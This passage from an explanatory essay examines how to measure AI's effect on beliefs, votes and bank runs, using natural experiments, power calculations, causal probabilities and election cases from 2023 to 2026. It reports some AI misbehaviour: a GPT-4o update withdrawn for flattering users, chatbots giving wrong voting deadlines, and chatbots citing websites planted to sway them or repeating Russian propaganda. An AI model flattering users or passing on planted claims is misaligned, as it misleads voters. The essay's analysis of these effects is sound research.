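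Individual friendships are no easier to interpret. The statisticians Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas showed in 2011 that researchers generally can't distinguish influence between friends from *homophily*, the tendency to befriend similar people, if they haven't measured the trait that draws the friends together. Anxious people, for example, may befriend other anxious people. If one of them asks an assistant about her bank on Monday and withdraws her money, and her friend does the same on Thursday, it looks as if the first persuaded the second, but each may have acted out of her own anxiety. Knowing who acted first doesn't settle it, because one could act before the other without influencing her.

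### Natural experiments

Sometimes an outside event changes who can use an AI for reasons unrelated to what those people believe. Researchers call this a *natural experiment*, and they can use it to estimate effects on whole regions, where nobody could assign access at random.

In 2023, Italy's data protection authority objected to ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting round internet blocks rose. The study measured behaviour but not beliefs. The quick recovery also illustrates a weakness of bans as a way to measure an AI's effect, since people who can evade a ban can keep using the AI.

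Outages are shorter but harder to anticipate. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that share trading fell while ChatGPT was down. Trading is again a measure of acts. Investors may have traded less because they had formed no new beliefs about companies or because they had lost a convenient tool, and the trading data don't show which. An outage of a few hours also removes the AI's help but not what users have already learned from it.

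A *staggered release*, in which a product reaches some places earlier than others, can show effects that take years to build up. DellaVigna and Kaplan's study of Fox News used the fact that cable companies added the channel at different times. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the vote grew by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had the channel than in towns that didn't. Votes are acts, so the study can't show which beliefs changed. ChatGPT reached most countries at once, which leaves few places to compare. The nearest equivalent compared Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese websites, but it counted posts, which are also acts.

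Developers also change their models without warning. The WildChat study described earlier used the dates of such changes, but it measured only what people typed to the chatbot. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. A daily survey of the same people, asking how confident they were and how they had acted on it, could have measured beliefs and actions together. Such a survey has to start before the change to record what people believed beforehand.

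### How large an effect must be to show

The *power* of a study is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For a yes-or-no question, the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the share who say yes and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 from a power of 80%. If about half of people say yes, detecting a difference of half a point takes 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.005², or nearly 160,000 people in each group. Asking everyone the question beforehand as well could cut this to about 57,000, if people's earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8.

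With groups of about 1,050 people, as in Kalla's experiment, researchers can reliably detect a difference as small as six points on such a question, or just under four if they include the earlier answers. They would therefore usually miss a true effect of one point.

Low engagement makes the effect much harder to detect. If 1% of voters reply to a text and the conversation persuades 5% of them, the average effect on everyone who got a text is 0.05 percentage points. Detecting it by comparing people who got a text with people who didn't would take nearly 16 million people in each group. The campaign could instead text everyone and randomly split those who reply between the persuasive bot and one that discusses a neutral topic. The effect among them would be 5 points, and detecting it would take about 1,600 people in each group, or about 320,000 texts in total. The Wisconsin group had enough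 replies to run this test, provided that about a third of the people who replied later answered a survey.

When an AI reaches everyone in a district, researchers must count each district as one observation. Suppose the change in vote share from one election to the next typically varies by 3 points between districts. Detecting a half-point effect would take 2 × 7.84 × (3 / 0.5)², or about 560 districts with the AI and as many without it. If a whole country gets the AI at once, researchers have only one observation.

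### Whether laboratory effects carry over

Researchers disagree about how much of an effect on paid volunteers carries over to ordinary life. Simon, who studies AI's social effects at Oxford, thinks being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that shifting an established view is harder still. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will go on consuming little political news, and that AI will reinforce existing habits more than it changes them. Tadepalli adds that the striking effects found in experiments are not visible outside them. Even AISI, the British institute behind some of the largest persuasion experiments, says there is currently little evidence of malicious AI persuasion at scale, though it warns that this may change.

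Experimenters can counter that everyday use of AI is growing quickly. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 200 million to 700 million in a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and tens of millions of people use AI companions. In their petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues describe AI's effects on people's actions as comparable to those of other methods in survey and field studies, and often larger. That comparison overstates AI's relative effect where the other methods had to win people's attention first. The team that tested expert persuaders acknowledges that exposure varies much more than persuasiveness, so the amount of persuasion people encounter may matter more than how persuasive it is. The team also acknowledges that the results may differ when more is at stake, as in a choice between candidates.

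Scarce attention is a serious obstacle for a campaign, which has to interrupt people. It is a much smaller obstacle for a developer whose assistant people already consult, because someone who asks it about a ballot measure is choosing to give it her attention. The developer's influence is limited by how often people ask and how far the answers lean. For now, they seem to lean only slightly. In the CITP Blog audit, only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation, and personalisation changed the slant by roughly 0.1 points on a seven-point scale.

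Chatbots that only inform people have also had little effect on votes. In an experiment described by Macdonald (2026), a chatbot improved people's understanding of where parties stood by about 13 percentage points, especially on issues they cared about, but hardly affected which party they preferred or how they intended to vote. Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly gave Californian voters either a chatbot or an ordinary digital voter guide before the referendums of November 2024. Those given the chatbot answered detailed questions better and were less overconfident, but it had no clear effect on whether they said they had voted or which side they said they chose. Neither chatbot was meant to persuade, so these results are weak evidence about an assistant with a deliberate bias.

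Polls and election results would probably have revealed an effect of several points on a whole population, so the lack of evidence that sceptics stress is a reason to doubt an effect that large. It is only weak evidence against an effect of half a point, because hardly any study so far could have detected one. Growth in use is no better as evidence for such an effect, because more use increases the total effect only if AI influences individual users, and it may not.

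A developer could run a large enough test, since two groups of 160,000 make up less than 0.05% of 700 million weekly users. Secretly giving some users a biased assistant before an election would be wrong, but the developer could instead switch off the memory feature for a random group of consenting users. This should reduce the assistant's slant towards each user's own party. The developer could then survey both groups about their views and whether they voted.

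## Judge whether AI changed a particular event

Even a perfect experiment on millions of users would give only an average effect, which doesn't show what happened in a single case. In the bank example, the AI increased withdrawals from 9.5% to 41% of depositors. It therefore caused many withdrawals, but some of the people who withdrew would have done so anyway, and the average doesn't show which ones.

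*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) illustrates the difference with a lawsuit. More than 3,000 women sued the drug company Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court would consider the first claim only for a dose of 80 milligrams, and found the second unproven in the two test cases. Experts on disease can testify only about groups of people, and *The Probability of Causation* (2017) calls the relevance of such testimony to any one person "at best indirect".

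### The but-for test

Courts usually treat an exposure as the cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) gives the example of a man called Anders, who developed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after a vaccination. Under this test, the vaccine caused his illness only if he would have stayed healthy without it, which nobody can observe.

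The answer also depends on how precisely an investigator describes the event and the alternative. A woman who took 80 milligrams of Lipitor a day for three years might have avoided diabetes if she had taken none, if she had taken 40 milligrams, or if she had stopped after two years. Dawid and Musio point out that each comparison requires a different imaginary world. Similarly, without the AI, a depositor who was going to close her account next month would not have withdrawn her money this week, but she would still have withdrawn it this year.

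Investigators must then decide what else to keep the same. Dawid and Musio call such choices "a matter of imagination rather than science". They mention American states that sued tobacco companies for healthcare costs caused by hiding the dangers of smoking. If the companies had published what they knew, many smokers would have quit and lived longer, and their care might have cost more. The states' claim seems to require comparison with a world in which people live just as long but in better health.

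Whether an AI caused a depositor to withdraw her money during a bank run can depend on whether we imagine removing the AI from her alone or from everyone. If she alone had lacked it, she might still have seen the queue outside the bank and joined it. If nobody had had it, there might have been no queue, and she might have left her money in the bank.

### The probability of necessity

An investigator who can't observe the imaginary world can still estimate a probability. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the *probability of necessity* as the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur. In the notation used earlier for the bank, it is

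PN = P(Y(0) = 0 | x = 1, Y(1) = 1)

Out of 1,000 depositors, 410 withdrew with the AI and 95 would have withdrawn without it. Even if all 95 are among the 410, the other 315 withdrew only because of the AI. So at least about 77% of those who withdrew (315 / 410) would not have done so without it. The true figure may be higher, because the AI may have reassured some of the 95 enough that they didn't withdraw. If it reassured all of them, the figure is 100%.

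This range assumes no confounding and that the depositor resembles the people the figures come from. To get exactly 77% instead of a minimum, an investigator must also assume what Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, which here means that the AI stopped nobody from withdrawing. That is doubtful for an assistant that answers questions, since some of its answers will calm people.

The minimum also equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the *risk ratio*, here 41 / 9.5 or about 4.3. Courts have often required a ratio above 2, because the probability of necessity then exceeds 50% and the cause is "more probable than not". Dawid and Musio warn that a lower ratio does not prove that the probability is 50% or less. If an AI raised withdrawals from 10% to 15%, the ratio would be 1.5, but the probability of necessity could be anywhere from 33% to 100%.

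More information about a depositor can change the verdict on whether the AI caused her withdrawal. Suppose half of the depositors bank online and half in branches, and 9.5% of each group would withdraw without the AI. With it, 72% of the online customers and 10% of the branch customers withdraw, which still averages 41%. The probability of necessity is at least 87% for an online customer who withdrew, but the minimum for a branch customer who withdrew is only 5%, which tells us almost nothing about whether the AI caused her withdrawal.

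These calculations treat each depositor's behaviour in both worlds as fixed. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, allow for outcomes that remain partly random even when every cause is known. If withdrawing were purely random, with the AI changing only the odds, a depositor who withdrew would have had the same 9.5% chance of withdrawing without the AI as everyone else, so the probability of necessity would be 90.5%. But depositors differ in hidden ways, such as how anxious they are, and Watson and Beckers prove that allowing for chance does not by itself change the original range. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) likewise concludes that even the best data on average effects leave uncertainty about a single case.

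### A bank that fails at 30%

The bank's failure can be easier to attribute to the AI than any one withdrawal. Suppose the bank fails if more than 30% of depositors withdraw. Without the AI, 9.5% would have withdrawn and the bank would have survived. With the AI, 41% withdrew and the bank failed. The AI was therefore necessary for the failure, although nobody can be sure whether any particular depositor withdrew because of it.

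However, dividing the failure between changed beliefs and direct action is impossible. If the AI had only changed beliefs, 23% of depositors would have withdrawn. If it had only affected them in other ways, such as by moving their money, 21.5% would have. The bank would have survived in either case, so each route was necessary for the entire failure. Someone who has to share out the blame could assign half to each, but only by convention.

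The verdict also depends on how much cash the bank holds.

| Bank fails if withdrawals exceed | No AI (9.5%) | Direct route only (21.5%) | Belief route only (23%) | Both routes (41%) | What the failure required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Neither route |
| 20% | Survives | Fails | Fails | Fails | Either route |
| 22% | Survives | Survives | Fails | Fails | The belief route |
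| 30% | Survives | Survives | Survives | Fails | Both routes |

Neither the AI's behavior nor the depositors' behavior changes from row to row. With a limit of 9%, the AI caused hundreds of withdrawals but not the failure. With a limit of 20%, an investigator who tested one route at a time would find that removing either the changed beliefs or the transfers would not have prevented the failure. She might then conclude that the AI played no part in it, although the bank would have survived without the AI.

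Elections have thresholds too, so an AI can change votes without changing the winner. An AI that moves one voter in 200 from one candidate to her only rival changes the margin by one percentage point. That is enough to change the winner if the rival won by half a point, but not if the rival won by ten.

### The US midterms of November 2026

For an AI-made message to change a vote, it usually has to reach someone and change a belief or a decision to act. Most of the evidence from the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 does not show whether such messages changed what people believed.

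The best-known figures are for advertising. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political adverts, had found 164 adverts made or enhanced with AI, with just under $80 million spent on them (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). The total reached 220 adverts and $137 million by 11 October (IBTimes UK, *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms*, 2026). By the last weekend it was close to 300 adverts and over $187 million, compared with about $50,000 in 2024 (CNA, *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*).

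Spending is a rough measure of exposure, since it shows how much campaigns paid to reach people but not how many watched or believed the adverts. The project finds the adverts through news reports, disclaimers and its own viewing, so it misses some. Its total also includes money for adverts that might have looked much the same without AI, because AI only touched up the pictures in several of them, as its researchers explain in Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026).

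For most of these adverts, the comparison is with a conventional advert that has a similar message. The two may differ partly in cost. IBTimes UK cites a campaign ad maker who said a scene that once cost about $2 million to film can now be generated for about $200,000. A campaign could spend the remaining $1.8 million on airtime, and AI would then affect the vote even if its scenes were no more persuasive than filmed ones.

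A candidate can lose votes to an advert and still win, so an election result alone doesn't show whether the adverts had an effect. Republicans and their allies sponsored 81% of the adverts in the October count, but the Democrats won by a landslide. CNA lists Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan and James Talarico in Texas among the winners. AI-made videos had shown El-Sayed laughing at cards reading "Celebrate 9/11" and Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon. The adverts may also have lost their sponsors votes, since CNA reports that some scenes were too absurd to believe and that voters may have found them manipulative.

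Many polls had predicted a Democratic victory, but that doesn't show the adverts had no effect either. The adverts had been running for months, so the polls already included any votes they had changed. Only an effect after the last polls could have appeared as a gap between the polls and the result.

Low exposure is more informative, because messages that hardly any voters see can't change many votes unless someone with a large audience repeats them. CNA cites the analysis firm Graphika, which found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew attention mostly from their own circles. A Russian operation called Doppelgänger made more than 150,000 posts, but that number doesn't show whether anyone read them.

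Campaign chatbots did reach voters. One firm reported 3 million texts and 35,000 conversations to CBS News, but those figures measure exposure and engagement. If 5% of the conversations changed a vote, they changed 1,750 votes across many races. Even if all of those voters had lived in one district with 300,000 voters and had switched from one candidate to her only rival, the margin would have changed by about 1.2 points.

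One supplier's AI also scores each voter's support for the candidate from 0 to 100. This is closer to a measure of attitude, but without a control group, researchers can't tell what the conversation changed. The scores can also affect votes. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, phoned voters whom the AI had rated as strongly opposed to him. If he persuaded any of them to vote for him, the AI helped to change their votes without persuading them itself.

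The Princeton audits measured the content of ChatGPT's answers. Just before the election, ChatGPT gave two outright recommendations in 576 answers to requests for voting advice (Princeton CITP, 2026). Princeton CITP repeated the audit from 11 to 14 November with 167 users, who now asked whom they *should have* voted for. ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers. It also stopped citing Democracy Works, a source of official voting information that had appeared in 78% of its earlier answers to such questions.

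The researchers can't tell whether the answers changed because the election was over or because the questions were in the past tense. But anyone who had used the later answers to reconstruct what ChatGPT told voters would have concluded that outright recommendations were about 16 times as common as they were. To judge a chatbot's part in an event, investigators need a record of its answers from before the event. But a record based on researchers' questions, as in these audits, doesn't show what users would have asked or whether they would have believed the answers.

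Errors about voting rules could affect an election without changing anyone's politics. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports a study in which the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good examined seven chatbots. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. In one example NPR saw, Claude was asked about voting in a Michigan district and gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

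This again measures content. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that some safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of their tests through a programming interface. The researchers replied that their comparison with the ordinary website found similar results. If someone can't vote because she believed a wrong registration deadline, the effect comes entirely through belief, but a survey about candidates would miss it because she still prefers the same candidate. Investigators could instead ask people who tried to register too late where they found the date.

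None of these figures compares voters who encountered AI with similar voters who did not. "No visible sway" therefore means only that nobody saw an effect. A measured effect of zero would come with an interval, such as −0.3 to 0.3 percentage points. An effect of half a point could easily have gone unnoticed. AI is unlikely to have decided the national result, because only a large effect could have decided a landslide, but the landslide is little evidence about the closest races. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher whom CNA interviewed, adds that election results can't show a gradual loss of trust in institutions.

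### Slovakia and Romania

Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023 became a well-known example of AI supposedly changing a result. Shortly before the vote, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election with a journalist. Both said the recording was fake, and fact-checkers found signs that someone had made it with AI. Robert Fico's party Smer then came first with 23.0% of the vote to Progressive Slovakia's 18.0%, and some commentators blamed the recording. The evidence that it was made with AI is fairly good, but nobody established how many votes it changed.

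Exit polls put Progressive Slovakia ahead, but Smer won. A late swing caused by the recording would not explain the difference, because exit pollsters question people who have already voted. The recording could explain it only if it affected which voters agreed to answer or what they admitted.

The but-for test also gives different answers for different events. Almost 74,000 people, or 2.5% of voters, would have had to switch from Smer to Progressive Slovakia for the two parties to tie. Fico's majority depended on far fewer votes. His coalition had 79 of the 150 seats, including ten from a small nationalist party that won 5.6% of the vote, just above the 5% a party needs to enter parliament. If that party had lost about 20,000 votes, it would have won no seats, and the other two coalition parties would have had about 73, three short of a majority. A recording could therefore have changed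 who governed without changing which party came first, but no measurement shows that this one did either.

In Romania, the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu unexpectedly won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024, with about 23% of the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December. Declassified intelligence documents had described coordinated TikTok accounts, paid influencers and undeclared campaign money. The court also referred to undisclosed use of AI, but the main methods described in the documents do not require AI-generated content. TikTok's recommendation system, which selects the videos people see, is also a kind of AI. Whether AI's part in the campaign was minor or central may therefore depend on whether the term covers only generated content or also includes recommendations.

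The court judged whether the election had been fair and lawful, so it didn't have to estimate how many votes the campaign had changed. Georgescu would have had to lose about 350,000 votes to miss the run-off, while only about 2,700 votes separated second and third place. A small effect could therefore have decided who he faced without explaining his own success. The annulment is easier to trace, because the judges ordered it based on what they believed about the campaign, whether or not the campaign had changed the result.

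### Material planted for chatbots to cite

An AI can also pass on influence that starts elsewhere. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) describes 37 websites that an unknown operator set up on 15 September 2026 and opened to the programs AI companies use to collect text. Ten of the sites posed as local news outlets. One, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published only 16 stories, all about the same Democratic candidate for Congress.

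NPR asked ChatGPT 37 questions about the candidates, and 19 of its answers cited at least one of these websites. None of Gemini's answers did, and the websites did not appear on the first page of Google's search results. NPR asked each question only once, so the exact share is uncertain, but a difference of 19 to zero is unlikely to be due to chance. The websites' influence therefore depended partly on how each company's chatbot selects sources.

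If an answer based on these websites changes a vote, the operator and the AI may both have been necessary, like the two routes in the example of the bank that fails at 30%. In an invented example, 40% of voters who use a search engine support a candidate whether or not the planted websites exist, because they never see them. Among chatbot users, support is 41% without the websites and 46% with them. The websites therefore add 5 points among chatbot users, and using the chatbot instead of the search engine adds 6 points when the websites exist. Adding these effects would give 11 points, but the total change, from 40% to 46%, is only 6. Someone deciding whether to block the websites needs the 5-point figure, while someone choosing between a chatbot and a search engine needs the 6-point figure.

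A citation alone doesn't prove that a planted website changed an answer. ChatGPT often cited the planted websites alongside others, such as the election guide Ballotpedia or the candidates' own pages, and might have given the same answer without the planted ones. A developer could test this by asking the same questions with the planted websites blocked. Researchers could then show the two sets of answers to randomly chosen voters and compare their views.

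The risk may be greatest in small elections. When NPR asked ChatGPT about five candidates for city councils in Michigan, ChatGPT cited a website from the network every time. Chatbots tend to cite questionable sources more often where credible ones are scarce, a situation researchers call a *data void*. A few hundred changed votes can decide a small election, and there may be no polls to show the change.

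Foreign governments can use the same method. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on false claims from Pravda, a Russian network of about 150 websites. About 34% of the 450 answers repeated the claims and 48% refuted them, according to Tweakers' *'Russisch netwerk kan AI-chatbots beïnvloeden met nepnieuws'*. Because the websites have hardly any human visitors, most of their influence on readers probably depends on chatbots and search engines.

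*Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns* (Sankaran, 2024) describes an earlier NewsGuard test, which also found that chatbots repeated Russian falsehoods in about a third of their answers and that some cited fake local newspapers. But NewsGuard chose the false stories, and one of its three types of question openly asked for disinformation, so the test doesn't measure how often ordinary users read such falsehoods.

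Campaigns also try to shape chatbots' answers openly, for instance through the design of candidates' websites, according to NOTUS. The but-for test can't distinguish this from planting fake news, because a candidate's website may be just as necessary for a changed vote as a fake newspaper. The two differ in what readers know about the source. Renée DiResta, a Georgetown researcher who studies online influence campaigns, told NPR that it makes sense for campaigns to write for chatbots, but that posing as a news outlet is deceptive.
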